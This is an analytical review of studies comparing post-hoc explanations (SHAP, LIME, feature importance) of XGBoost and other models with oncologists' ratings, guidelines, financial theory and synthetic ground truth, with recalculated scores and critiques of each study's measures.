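The plain Jaccard index in the previous section treats a feature as either present or absent. The weighted version also takes account of how important the feature is on each list. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues turned ratings of 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 3, 2 and 1, and gave a feature without a rating a weight of 0. The similarity is then

$$J = \frac{\min(e_1, r_1) + \dots + \min(e_n, r_n)}{\max(e_1, r_1) + \dots + \max(e_n, r_n)}$$

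where *e*₁ is the weight of the first feature in the explanation, *r*₁ is its weight in the reference, and so on for all *n* features. For each feature, the smaller of the two weights goes into the top of the fraction and the larger into the bottom. Identical ratings give 1, and two lists with no feature in common give 0.

For impurity importance and the guideline, the weights on the minimum set are:

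| Feature | Guideline | XGBoost | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For XGBoost, the smaller weights add up to 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 and the larger ones to 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, so the similarity is 10/11, or 0.91. For the tree, the smaller weights add up to 1 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6. The larger ones again add up to 11, because the guideline's weights for T and M still count, so the similarity is 6/11, or 0.55.

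The researchers preferred this overlap measure to Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which give a disagreement about the most important feature no more weight than one about the fiftieth. They also argued that guidelines tend to group relevant factors rather than rank them strictly, and that doctors can easily understand overlap.

One weakness is that the study converts an explainer's scores into three ratings without giving the cut-offs. On the minimum set, the tree's permutation importance was 0.118 for stage and 0.050 for age, and these became ratings of 1 for stage and 2 for age. The software's reported uncertainty for age, 0.083, was larger than the score itself. With so few features, one rating can make a visible difference. If age had received a 3 instead of a 2 under impurity importance, XGBoost would have matched the guideline perfectly.

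The ratings, like the other scores for comparing lists, also don't account for the direction of an effect. The study therefore tests whether models use the features that experts would use, but not whether they use them in the same way.

### The published scores

Similarity with the oncologists' ratings was as follows, with XGBoost first and the tree second in each cell:

| Feature set | Impurity | Permutation | SHAP | LIME |
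|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (5) | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.63 |
| Recommended (14) | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Maximum (27) | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

XGBoost beats the decision tree in every cell and in every comparison with the guideline. The choice of explainer matters nearly as much as the choice of model. On the recommended set, XGBoost's score ranges from 0.37 to 0.66 depending on the explainer, although the model and the oncologists' ratings stay the same.

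The LIME scores changed a lot between the two versions of the study. In the 2024 preprint, LIME reversed the order of the models on the recommended set, with 0.24 for XGBoost and 0.29 for the tree. For the published version, the researchers redid the LIME analysis. They ran it on every patient, set it to return up to ten features for each, and kept the features returned most often.

The preprint's ratings do not support that reversal. In the preprint, LIME listed four features for each model, and recalculating the scores from its table gives 0.29 for both. In the published version, LIME listed all 14 features for XGBoost and ten for the tree, and XGBoost, with the longer list, scored higher. Longer lists also help to explain why both scores rose so much. The oncologists' weights for the 14 features add up to 37, and four features can contribute at most 12 of these, so a four-feature list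 can score no higher than 0.32.

The oncologists' ratings changed too. The preprint contained two versions of them, which differed on four features: the year of diagnosis, the cancer's current status, the tumour's grade and whether it was an invasive adenocarcinoma. The 2026 version uses one set of ratings throughout. This lowered the oncologists' similarity to the guideline on the recommended set from 0.82 to 0.71, and their similarity to SHAP on the tree from 0.33 to 0.30. The order of the two models under SHAP stayed the same, but these drops show how much a score can move when a few expert ratings change.

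### The tree's shorter list

On the minimum set, the tree uses only age, stage and N. SHAP gives these three features the same ratings for the tree as for XGBoost, and so does impurity importance. If the comparison covered only these features, SHAP's similarity with the oncologists would be 6/8 = 0.75 for both models. The difference between 0.69 and 0.50 therefore comes entirely from T and M, which only XGBoost uses.

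Impurity importance gives the tree ratings of 2 for age, 1 for stage and 2 for N, the same as the oncologists' ratings. The tree still scores only 7/11 = 0.64, because the denominator includes the oncologists' weights for T and M. No explanation that names only those three features can score higher.

An oncologist may not mind that M is missing from the tree. Stage IV means the cancer has spread to distant organs, which M also records, so a tree that tests stage can separate these patients without testing M. T and N overlap with stage in a similar way. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues note that doctors rated M highly and that the models largely left it out, but M may add little to a model that already uses stage. People rating features one at a time can give full marks to two that carry the same information, even though a small tree doesn't need both.

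The same limit gets worse as the number of features grows. The oncologists' weights add up to 11 on the minimum set, 37 on the recommended set and 51 on the maximum set, while the SHAP explanations for the three trees include three, six and four features. The next table compares the SHAP scores with the highest score possible for an explanation that includes only the tree's features. The study does not include this ceiling or the column for a uniform explanation, and both are recalculations from the published ratings.

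| Feature set | SHAP, XGBoost | SHAP, tree | Ceiling for the tree's features | Uniform explanation | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (5) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recommended (14) | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Maximum (27) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

On the maximum set, the tree scored 0.15, close to the 0.18 that was the highest possible with the features it used, so the low score does not mean an almost complete mismatch. Different features would not have helped much. Even a tree with four features that both the oncologists and SHAP rated highly relevant would score only 12/51 = 0.24.

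Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues recognise that the tree scores low because it uses few features, and they describe it as more "decisive". They attribute the general fall in scores on larger feature sets to the ambiguity of rating so many features exactly. This probably plays a part, since the guideline's similarity to the oncologists also falls, from 0.75 to 0.63, but the tree's falls much more, from 0.50 to 0.15.

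Another problem with the maximum set is that the oncologists gave top ratings to three features that doctors learn only after treatment: the success of the therapy, new tumours and the time until a new tumour. These features make up 9 of the 51 points. A model for choosing a treatment should not use them, but it would lose points for leaving them out.

### An explanation without any information

If longer lists score higher, an explanation might do well just by listing every feature. The uniform explanation in the table rates every feature as "relevant", regardless of the model or the patients. It doesn't show which features matter more, so a useful explanation should score much higher.

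The uniform explanation gives all five features in the minimum set a weight of 2. Against the guideline, the smaller of the two weights for each feature add up to 9 and the larger ones to 11, so it scores 9/11 = 0.82. Against the oncologists, it scores 9/12 = 0.75. SHAP on XGBoost scores lower on both, at 0.75 and 0.69. Among the other explanations of XGBoost, impurity importance beats the uniform explanation against both references, and permutation importance and LIME beat it against the oncologists. Every explanation of the decision tree scores below the uniform explanation.

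On the larger sets, the uniform explanation is closer to the oncologists than any explanation of either model. Its similarity with them is 0.76 on the recommended set and 0.59 on the maximum set, compared with 0.66 and 0.40 for the best explainer on each set. On the recommended set, it is also closer to the oncologists than the guideline is.

The recommended set shows why this happens. The researchers built it from features that the oncologists had rated 1 or 2, so each has a weight of 2 or 3 in the reference. Whenever an explanation adds another of these features with a weight of 2, the score rises because the numerator grows by 2 and the denominator stays the same.

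Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues chose weighted Jaccard similarity partly because it penalises explanations for crediting features that doctors consider irrelevant. The recommended set has no such features, because the oncologists had already removed them, so the models could hardly have used one. The penalty does apply on the maximum set, where the uniform explanation loses points for the six unrated features but still scores higher than all the explainers.

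The random forest shows that a model can score high on similarity to the oncologists without having learned much. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues calculated similarities only for the tree and XGBoost, the two more accurate models, but they also published the forest's ratings. Under SHAP, those ratings match the oncologists' on every feature in the minimum set except M, which SHAP rates 2 and the panel rated 1. The forest's similarity is therefore 10/11 = 0.91, the highest of the three models and well above XGBoost's 0.69. Yet the forest was right for only 54% of patients, and its precision and recall are roughly what a model would get by making the same prediction for nearly everyone.

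The scores are thus weak evidence that XGBoost reasons more like an oncologist than a small tree does. They show that XGBoost spreads importance over more features and that an oncologist asked to rate features also marks many of them as relevant, though she may not use all of them for one patient. If each explanation were allowed the same number of features, XGBoost would lose the advantage of a longer list, and the two models would be level on the minimum set, with the three features they share.

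### Whether the ratings describe the models

A similarity score also depends on how accurately the explainer reflects the model. That accuracy is easier to check for a decision tree than for XGBoost, because anyone can see which features a tree tests.

The tree for the minimum set tests N, but its permutation importance for N is zero. This can happen because the study bases permutation importance on accuracy, which falls only if a prediction switches between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy. A test on N may lead to two leaves that predict the same treatment with different probabilities, say 60% and 80%. Shuffling N would then change the probabilities but not the predicted treatment. N's importance was exactly zero in every shuffle, which fits this explanation. Impurity importance and SHAP can pick up such a difference in probabilities, and both gave N some importance. The tree's permutation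 importance therefore scores only 0.45 against the oncologists, compared with 0.64 for its impurity importance.

The ratings for the recommended set have a more serious problem. Both versions of the study list that tree as having a maximum depth of two, which allows one test at the top and one on each branch, so it can use at most three features. But the table of ratings gives impurity importance to six: age, stage, year of diagnosis, cancer status, tumour dimension and residual tumour. A feature has impurity importance only if the tree tests it, so either the ratings come from a larger tree or the listed depth is wrong. This makes the tree's scores on the recommended set uncertain. The minimum set doesn't have this problem, because its tree has a listed depth of three and could use all three of its features.

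LIME's explanations include features that the tree does not use. For one patient in the minimum set, LIME ranked T among the three most important features, although T has no impurity importance in the tree, which means the tree never tests it. On the recommended set, LIME listed ten features, four of which have no impurity importance: adenocarcinoma invasion, histological type, tumour grade and type of surgery. This is probably because LIME was set to list up to ten features and the linear model it fits contains small random effects.

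The oncologists had rated all four as relevant or highly relevant, so these errors raised LIME's similarity with the oncologists for the tree from 0.39 (15/38) to 0.58.

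## What have other head-to-head comparisons found?

XGBoost's lead in the pancreatic cancer study came mostly from its longer list of features. A fairer comparison would use lists of the same length for every model and score them against features that experts had named beforehand. The readmission task in the 2023 study by Brankovic and colleagues meets both conditions.

### Readmission and deterioration in hospital

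Brankovic and colleagues trained three models on records from a children's hospital in Brisbane. They explained XGBoost with SHAP and a sparse linear model by its weights. For a neural network they used deep Taylor decomposition, which works backwards through the network's layers and divides the output among the features. The top five features of each model were:

| Rank | XGBoost (SHAP) | Sparse linear model | Neural network |
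|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays |
| 2 | Number of different pathology tests | Previous inpatient stays, squared | Emergency department presentations |
| 3 | Elective status not assigned | Number of different pathology tests | Age |
| 4 | Length of stay | Admission source | Previous inpatient stays, squared |
| 5 | Planned the same day | Elective status not assigned | Elective status: emergency |

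The researchers counted XGBoost and the neural network as each matching at least three of the five predictors that the hospital administrators had named, and the linear model as matching only one. The neural network clearly matches previous inpatient stays, emergency visits and age. XGBoost's third match is doubtful, so a strict count gives it two, one more than the linear model.

This result surprised Brankovic and colleagues, because clinicians accept regression more readily than other models. They suggested that children might be an unusual group and called for the same analysis in adults. The result may also reflect the linear model's need for a squared copy of a feature to fit a curve. The squared count of previous stays ranked second on its list. Boosted trees don't need a squared copy, because squaring a count leaves the patients in the same order. If the researchers had merged the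 count with its square, another feature would have moved into the linear model's top five, possibly one that the administrators had named. But the neural network's list also included the squared count, and it still matched three predictors.

The second task, predicting which adults would deteriorate on the ward, has no clear winner. XGBoost and the linear model have the same top two features, length of stay and oxygen saturation. XGBoost's next three are systolic blood pressure, the number of recorded vital signs and the lowest oxygen saturation. The linear model's next three are diastolic blood pressure and two counts of how often staff had taken a measurement. Both lists contain two distinct vital signs, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The neural network's list contains three, including level of consciousness, which is on neither of the other lists. Brankovic and colleagues called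 the agreement with clinical knowledge "reasonable but inconsistent", but for this task they had no expert list made before the analysis.

They also point out that different models can pick different features from a group of related ones, much as the pancreatic cancer tree used stage but not M.

### Lung cancer and intensive care

In *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), Duell, Fan and colleagues trained three models to predict whether lung cancer patients would survive. XGBoost was right for 78% of patients, logistic regression for 68%, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalised additive model that learns its curves by boosting, for 67%. The researchers dropped the two transparent models because XGBoost was more accurate, and never examined which features those models had used, so their study compares explainers of one black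 box.

Duell and colleagues also had no clinicians and relied on published medical knowledge. SHAP's three most important features for XGBoost were M, T and N, the components of cancer staging, and medical researchers also consider stage the most important guide to survival. The match is weaker below these three. An earlier study they cite ranks the tumour's grade next, then sex, age and general fitness, while SHAP ranked the tumour's cell type and the patient's weight next.

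The explainers also agreed only on the most obvious feature, M. For one patient, SHAP and LIME both ranked M first, and Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction, produced a rule containing only M. SHAP ranked N second, while LIME ranked the tumour's behaviour (such as whether it is malignant) second. Almost any competent model of death from lung cancer would rely on whether the cancer has spread, so agreement on M is an easy test to pass.

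Duell and colleagues used 49,456 patient records from the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset that imitates English cancer registrations. An explanation of a model trained on these records can reflect only the medical relationships that the synthetic data preserved.

In the master's thesis *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, Dingle (2023) explained both interpretable and black-box models and consulted a panel of clinical experts. The models predicted which patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, would die. Dingle compared the weights of logistic regression with SHAP values for several neural networks, but did not include boosted trees. Both kinds of model prioritized clinically relevant features, and the models that predicted better did so more strongly.

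The black boxes predicted only slightly better, with an AUC 0.0185 higher. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The panel checked the results after the models had produced them, which is a less strict test than comparing them with a list written in advance.

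Dingle also retrained models on only their most important features. Some of the better models came within 0.02 of their original AUC with just 1% to 5% of the features. Dingle concludes that the explanations had identified the features the models relied on. But a retrained model may work differently from the one that SHAP explained, so the result is more direct evidence that those features carry most of the information about the outcome.

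Other medical comparisons lack a panel of this kind. *Explainability in action* compares risk factors from the clinical literature with SHAP scores for a random forest, the curves of an EBM and the attention profiles of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. It reports no review by clinicians. Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) evaluated LIME in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*. A test of LIME can show how well it performs, but comparing it with transparent models requires explanations from both.

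### Corporate bond defaults

In finance, an analyst can compare a model's explanations with economic theory. Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, used the 2018 accounts of 6,471 bond issuers to predict which would default in 2019. They trained logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost on the same 16 indicators, such as return on assets and the share of short-term debt. According to the theory, the risk of default rises with three of the indicators and falls with the other 13.

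This makes it a test of direction, which the comparisons of lists above leave out. Zhang and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to all four models, including the transparent ones, and averaged each indicator's scores over the test companies. If the average was positive, they took the indicator to raise the risk. The study lists the signs without adding them up. The totals are:

| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
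|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Signs matching theory, LIME (of 16) | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Signs matching theory, SHAP (of 16) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

XGBoost matches the theory best under both explainers. However, guessing that every indicator lowers the risk would get 13 of the 16 signs right, more than any of the models. XGBoost's nine under SHAP is barely better than the eight that random guessing would average.

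A deeper problem is that a feature's average SHAP value doesn't reliably show the direction of its effect. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is normally its weight times the difference between the company's value and the average value. Suppose the weight for return on assets is −2, so that higher returns always lower the predicted risk, and the average return is 5. A company with a return of 4 gets a SHAP value of −2 × (4 − 5) = +2, and a company with a return of 6 gets −2, so the two cancel out. If the test companies' mean return is slightly below 5, their mean SHAP value will be positive, even though higher returns lower the predicted risk.

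The results for logistic regression suggest that this happened. Each indicator in such a model moves the prediction in only one direction, yet the averages from LIME and SHAP have opposite signs for eight of the 16 indicators, so at least one explainer must have given the wrong direction for each of those eight. Zhang and colleagues could have read the directions from the model's weights. For XGBoost, they could have plotted SHAP values against each indicator to see whether they rose or fell.

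Only 50 of the 6,471 companies defaulted. With a fifth set aside for testing, the test set would contain about ten defaulters, too few to estimate the AUC precisely. Some of the averages, such as XGBoost's SHAP score for the auditor's opinion, are zero to four decimal places but still count as positive in the comparison with theory.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in a different measure. They proposed that a model is interpretable if LIME and SHAP agree about it, and measured agreement by cosine similarity:

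$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_n^2}}$$

Here *a*₁ is the first feature's score from one explainer and *b*₁ is its score from the other. The result is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The result was 0.35 for logistic regression, 0.17 for the decision tree, 0.14 for the random forest and −0.02 for XGBoost. This order fits the common view that simpler models are easier to interpret.

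But the score for logistic regression depends almost entirely on one indicator, income growth, whose average SHAP value of 23.5 is more than six times as large as any other. Without it, the similarity falls from 0.35 to about −0.49. The signs do not support the ranking either, since LIME and SHAP agree in sign on 11 indicators for XGBoost and on eight for logistic regression. The text of the study gives these counts as three and nine. A person can also read a small decision tree even if two explainers disagree about it.

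### Whether transparent models agree with one another

If transparency itself made explanations more human-like, one might expect transparent models to give similar explanations. *A Quantitative Comparison of Local Explanation Methods*, a master's thesis by de Bondt (2020), tested how similar they are by comparing XGBoost and SHAP with three transparent models: logistic regression, an EBM, and SLIM (a sparse linear model with whole-number weights, much like a scorecard). Each produces one score per feature for a single prediction, so de Bondt could calculate the cosine similarity between any two explanations.

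On average over eight datasets, which included heart disease, bankruptcy and spam, the similarities were:

| | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| EBM | | | 0.66 |

The EBM's explanations resembled those of the black box much more than those of the other transparent models. According to De Bondt, this is because the EBM and XGBoost can fit curved effects, while SLIM and logistic regression can fit only straight lines.

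De Bondt generated 5,000 artificial cases from a known rule to test which explanations were right. When the rule was linear, all four models predicted about equally well, but the two linear models gave explanations much closer to the rule. As the rule became more curved, the linear models' predictions and explanations both got worse, until the EBM and XGBoost with SHAP gave the more accurate explanations.

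Part of this difference comes from how the methods define a contribution. The linear version of the rule multiplies both years of experience and weekly working hours by 0.4, so 5 years of experience and a 41-hour week contribute 2 and 16.4. SHAP instead measures contributions relative to the average. With averages of 10 years and 40 hours, it would give −2 and 0.4 even if XGBoost had learned the rule perfectly. The cosine similarity between these two explanations is 0.08. The linear models multiply weight by value, as the rule does, so this mismatch doesn't lower their similarity to the rule.

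An EBM also centres its curves around an average, which brings it closer to SHAP. The pairs in the table may therefore partly reflect two conventions for calculating a feature's contribution. The models also use different numbers of features. On the heart disease data, SLIM dropped 28 of 32, XGBoost dropped seven, and the EBM kept them all.

De Bondt also surveyed 14 data professionals at one company. They rated SLIM easiest to understand, at 5.8 out of 7, but nine preferred XGBoost with SHAP, four preferred logistic regression and one preferred SLIM. They had seen each model's predictive performance before choosing, and most of those who chose XGBoost cited its performance. Their preference is therefore weak evidence of whether its explanations resemble human reasoning.

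### Rules in place of explainers

Two further studies have no human benchmark, but they test whether an analyst needs a post-hoc explainer at all. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, trained a random forest and used GLocalX, a post-hoc method, to summarise it as a set of if-then rules. They separately trained JRip, which learns such rules directly from the data. They then measured fidelity, defined here as how closely the rules' predictions matched the forest's.

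JRip learned its rules without access to the forest, yet its predictions matched the forest's more often than GLocalX's did on all four datasets. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, JRip's fidelity was 0.957 and GLocalX's was 0.942. JRip used 28 rules and GLocalX used ten, but a GLocalX version with 26 rules scored lower, at 0.929. On German credit data, JRip scored 0.809 and GLocalX 0.764. JRip had the advantage of learning from 80% of the data, while GLocalX extracted its rules from a separate 20%.

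In a second comparison, the researchers tested a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions against MAPLE, a post-hoc method that fits a linear model to similar training cases. The additive model had higher fidelity on five of six datasets, including one on credit card fraud (0.989 against 0.955). MAPLE had higher fidelity on the sixth, a bank's marketing data, although the researchers write that the additive model won on every dataset. For this comparison, they reduced each method to a single weight per feature, which discards the curves that make an additive model useful.

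The explanations were quite different. Marital status was highly important in the additive model of earnings but hardly mattered in MAPLE's explanation. JRip's rules also relied on marital status and education, while the GLocalX rules printed in the study use age, working hours and capital gains. Two explanations can thus reproduce a black box's outputs about equally well and still differ in how closely they match a human expert's reasoning.

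*Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models* (Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa, 2022) tested a decision tree against rules that Anchors and two similar methods had extracted from seven kinds of black box, measuring how well each predicted the true outcomes. The tree did better on three small datasets (banknotes, types of glass and iris flowers). Anchors did slightly better on wine and cancer data and considerably better at predicting who survived the Titanic.

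Kuk and colleagues reported only each post-hoc method's best result across the black boxes, which favoured those methods. But software faults gave one method, LORE, scores of zero on some datasets. All the models ran on default settings, so a better-tuned tree or black box might have changed the order. The study can show whether a rule predicts well, but a rule can predict well using features that no expert would choose.

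### The comparisons side by side

Across these studies, explanations of black-box models tend to come closer to the human or theoretical reference, but usually by a small margin or under a flawed measure. The readmission task is the fairest test, and XGBoost's lead over the linear model there comes from one or two features.

| Study | Models | Yardstick | Which came closer | Equal number of features? |
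|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues (2026) | XGBoost; decision tree | Oncologists' ratings and a guideline | XGBoost | No |
| Brankovic and colleagues, readmission | XGBoost; neural network; sparse linear model | Administrators' five predictors | Neural network, then XGBoost | Yes, five each |
| Brankovic and colleagues, deterioration | The same three | Clinical knowledge | No clear winner | Yes, five each |
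| Duell and colleagues | XGBoost only, after dropping two transparent models | Medical literature | No comparison | Does not apply |
| Dingle | Neural networks and other black boxes; logistic regression | Panel of clinical experts | Models that predicted better | Unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | XGBoost; random forest; decision tree; logistic regression | Direction of effect in financial theory | XGBoost, but below a constant guess | Yes, 16 each |
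| de Bondt | XGBoost; EBM; SLIM; logistic regression | Known rule in artificial data | Linear models for a linear rule; XGBoost and EBM for a curved one | No |
| Mahya and Fürnkranz | Rule learner and additive model; GLocalX and MAPLE | Black box's predictions | Transparent models on most datasets | No |
| Kuk and colleagues | Decision tree; rules from seven kinds of black box | True outcomes | Tree on three datasets, Anchors on three | No |

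## Do post-hoc explainers report what boosted trees use?

Suppose SHAP names postcode as a leading reason for a heart-disease model's predictions, and a cardiologist objects. The explainer may have misreported a model that hardly uses postcode. The model may have overfitted and picked up a chance pattern. Or postcode may really predict heart disease in these data, perhaps because patients from one district come to hospital late. An analyst can check these possibilities in turn:

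| Source of the mismatch | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Change the postcode and run the model again | The predictions stay the same |
| Model | Shuffle postcode among new patients | The predictions change, but accuracy does not fall |
| Data | Shuffle postcode among new patients | Accuracy falls |

If accuracy falls, postcode carries real information in these data, but the reason is still unknown. The hospital comparisons in the previous section did not include these checks, which are easier to do on artificial data generated by a known rule.

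### A test with a known answer

Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) ran such a test in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*. Their employer, Interpretable AI, sells Optimal Trees, a method that optimises all the splits in a decision tree together. They compared it with CART, the classic algorithm that chooses splits greedily, and with XGBoost, which they explained using both its own importance scores and SHAP.

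The first experiment has six features. X1, X2 and X3 are random numbers between 0 and 1 that have no effect on the outcome. X4 is a similar number with a quarter of its values missing, X5 is rounded to one decimal place, and X6 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A tree with three tests generates the outcome:

| X6 | Second test | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X4 is at most 0.5 or missing | 1 |
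| 0 | X4 is above 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | X5 is at most 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | X5 is above 0.5 | 4 |

Dunn and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 2, trained the models on 100 to 5,000 cases, and repeated everything 2,000 times. With 5,000 cases and the lower noise, the average scores were:

| Feature | Expected | Optimal Trees | CART | XGBoost's own score | SHAP on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
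| X1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 0.0662 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0658 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 0.0653 |
| X4 | 0.1 | 0.1005 | 0.1006 | 0.0192 | 0.1412 |
| X5 | 0.1 | 0.1061 | 0.1062 | 0.0337 | 0.1360 |
| X6 | 0.8 | 0.7932 | 0.7930 | 0.9189 | 0.5256 |

The single trees came very close to the expected scores. SHAP gave the three irrelevant features about a fifth of the credit and gave X6 much less than 0.8. Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for choosing features, with or without SHAP.

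### The wrong target for SHAP

The expected scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are shares of variance. X6 moves the average outcome from 1.5 to 3.5, which accounts for a variance of 1. X4 and X5 each account for a variance of 0.25 in half of the cases, or 0.125 overall. The total is 1.25, so X6's share is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, and X4 and X5 each have a share of 0.125 ÷ 1.25 = 0.1. Impurity importance, the score used for the single trees, measures these shares.

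SHAP values are in the units of the outcome, not squared units. Dunn and colleagues do not describe how they combined them into one score per feature, but the usual way is to average the absolute values. In a model that had learned the rule perfectly, X6 would raise or lower the prediction by about 1 on average. X4 would contribute 0.375 when X6 is 0 and 0.125 when X6 is 1, an average of 0.25, and X5 would also average 0.25. X4 gets some credit even when X6 is 1 because SHAP averages over different orders of adding the features, including those in which X4 is added before X6. The contributions add up to 1.5, so the shares are 0.67 for X6 and 0.17 each for X4 and X5. With the missing values in X4 and the rounding of X5, the shares become 0.68 for X6, 0.15 for X4 and 0.16 for X5.

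A perfect model would therefore look wrong against a target of 0.8. Among the three relevant features alone, SHAP's shares are 0.65 for X6, 0.18 for X4 and 0.17 for X5, close to the perfect model's. Most of the remaining error is credit given to X1, X2 and X3.

XGBoost probably did use these features, because its own scores for all three were above zero. A feature that no tree splits on scores zero, both in XGBoost's own scores and in SHAP for trees. The amounts look different partly because of the squaring. X1's SHAP score is about an eighth of X6's, which becomes about a sixty-fourth when squared.

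The effect of noise also suggests overfitting. When Dunn and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 2, the irrelevant features' share rose from 0.20 to 0.32 under SHAP and from 0.03 to 0.10 under XGBoost's own score. A model that fits noise should use irrelevant features more as the noise grows. The researchers pruned the single trees using validation data. They tuned only tree depth for XGBoost, though they report that tuning other settings made no difference. They give no prediction errors for this experiment, which would have helped to show how much each model overfitted.

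They also did not apply SHAP to the single trees. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the explainer, so it cannot show which caused the difference. SHAP would assign X1 zero importance in a tree that never tests X1, so it would look much better on an Optimal Tree than on XGBoost.

Single trees had another advantage, since the rule was itself a small tree. Dunn and colleagues also used trees as the rules in a second experiment, generating them at random with up to 15 tests on three of seven features. With 5,000 cases, Optimal Trees and XGBoost predicted almost equally well (99.84% and 99.81% correct). By then XGBoost's own score for the irrelevant features was close to zero, while SHAP's was falling more slowly. If XGBoost was overfitting, we would expect more data to lower these scores.

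Dunn and colleagues are right that an analyst who keeps every feature with a SHAP score above zero will keep irrelevant ones. But studies that compare explanations with human reasoning often use only a short list of top features. Ranked by average score, SHAP's top three are X6, X4 and X5 at both noise levels, so its feature agreement with the true rule is 3/3. A single run at the higher noise level could easily give a different top three, because the averages for X5 (0.115) and X1 (0.107) are close.

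### Two features with the same information

The features in that experiment were independent, unlike those in most medical records. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from weight, waist circumference and smoking. Weight and waist are measured on a common scale, and each patient's two values are nearly identical. The true risk score rises 4 points for each step in weight. Smoking puts a smoker 3 points above the average patient.

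When two features are nearly identical, small chance differences in the sample determine which one each boosted tree tests. The finished model may add 2 points for each step in weight and 2 for each step in waist. For a smoker one step above average on both, SHAP then gives 3 points to smoking, 2 to weight and 2 to waist. A cardiologist who regards weight and waist as one risk factor might name weight first and smoking second. SHAP ranks weight below smoking, even though the model's 4-point total for body size matches her view of how much it matters.

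The mismatch in this case comes from asking about two features that carry the same information, not from a mistake by the model or SHAP. To avoid it, an analyst can ask the cardiologist to group such features before the comparison, then add up the SHAP values in each group, which gives body size 4 points and smoking 3. The checks at the start of this section need the same grouping, because shuffling weight alone leaves waist unchanged, and the loss of accuracy then understates how much the model depends on body size.

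### True to the model or true to the data

A model that used only weight, or only waist, would make almost the same predictions. Whether its SHAP values would also be the same depends on how SHAP handles features it treats as unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two rules for doing this.

Under the interventional rule, SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. If it knows only that a patient is heavy, it still gives her the waists of thin patients as well as heavy ones. Under the observational rule, it uses only waists that are plausible for someone of her weight. For the smoker above, the results are:

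| Points per step in the model | Interventional (weight, waist, smoking) | Observational (weight, waist, smoking) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for weight | 4, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 2 for weight, 2 for waist | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 4 for waist | 0, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

The interventional values show which features each model uses, which Chen and colleagues call being "true to the model". The observational values follow the correlations in the data, so they are the same for all three models and give waist 2 points even in a model that doesn't use it.

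Chen and colleagues found the same effect in survey records of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some and gave the other features less than interventional SHAP did.

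Higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death in this model, which a cardiologist would probably find strange. For a linear model, the direction that interventional SHAP shows comes from the model's weights, so SHAP reported this effect's direction correctly. The cause must be in the model or the data, perhaps the correlation between blood pressure and age.

Chen and colleagues ran two more experiments to show that each rule has its uses. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional order. This follows almost entirely from the definition, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. But the interventional order does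 suit a rejected applicant, who gains nothing from changing a feature that the bank's model ignores.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. Interventional SHAP also recovered more of the 40 genes when they switched to a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Changing either the explainer or the model can therefore improve the match with biology.

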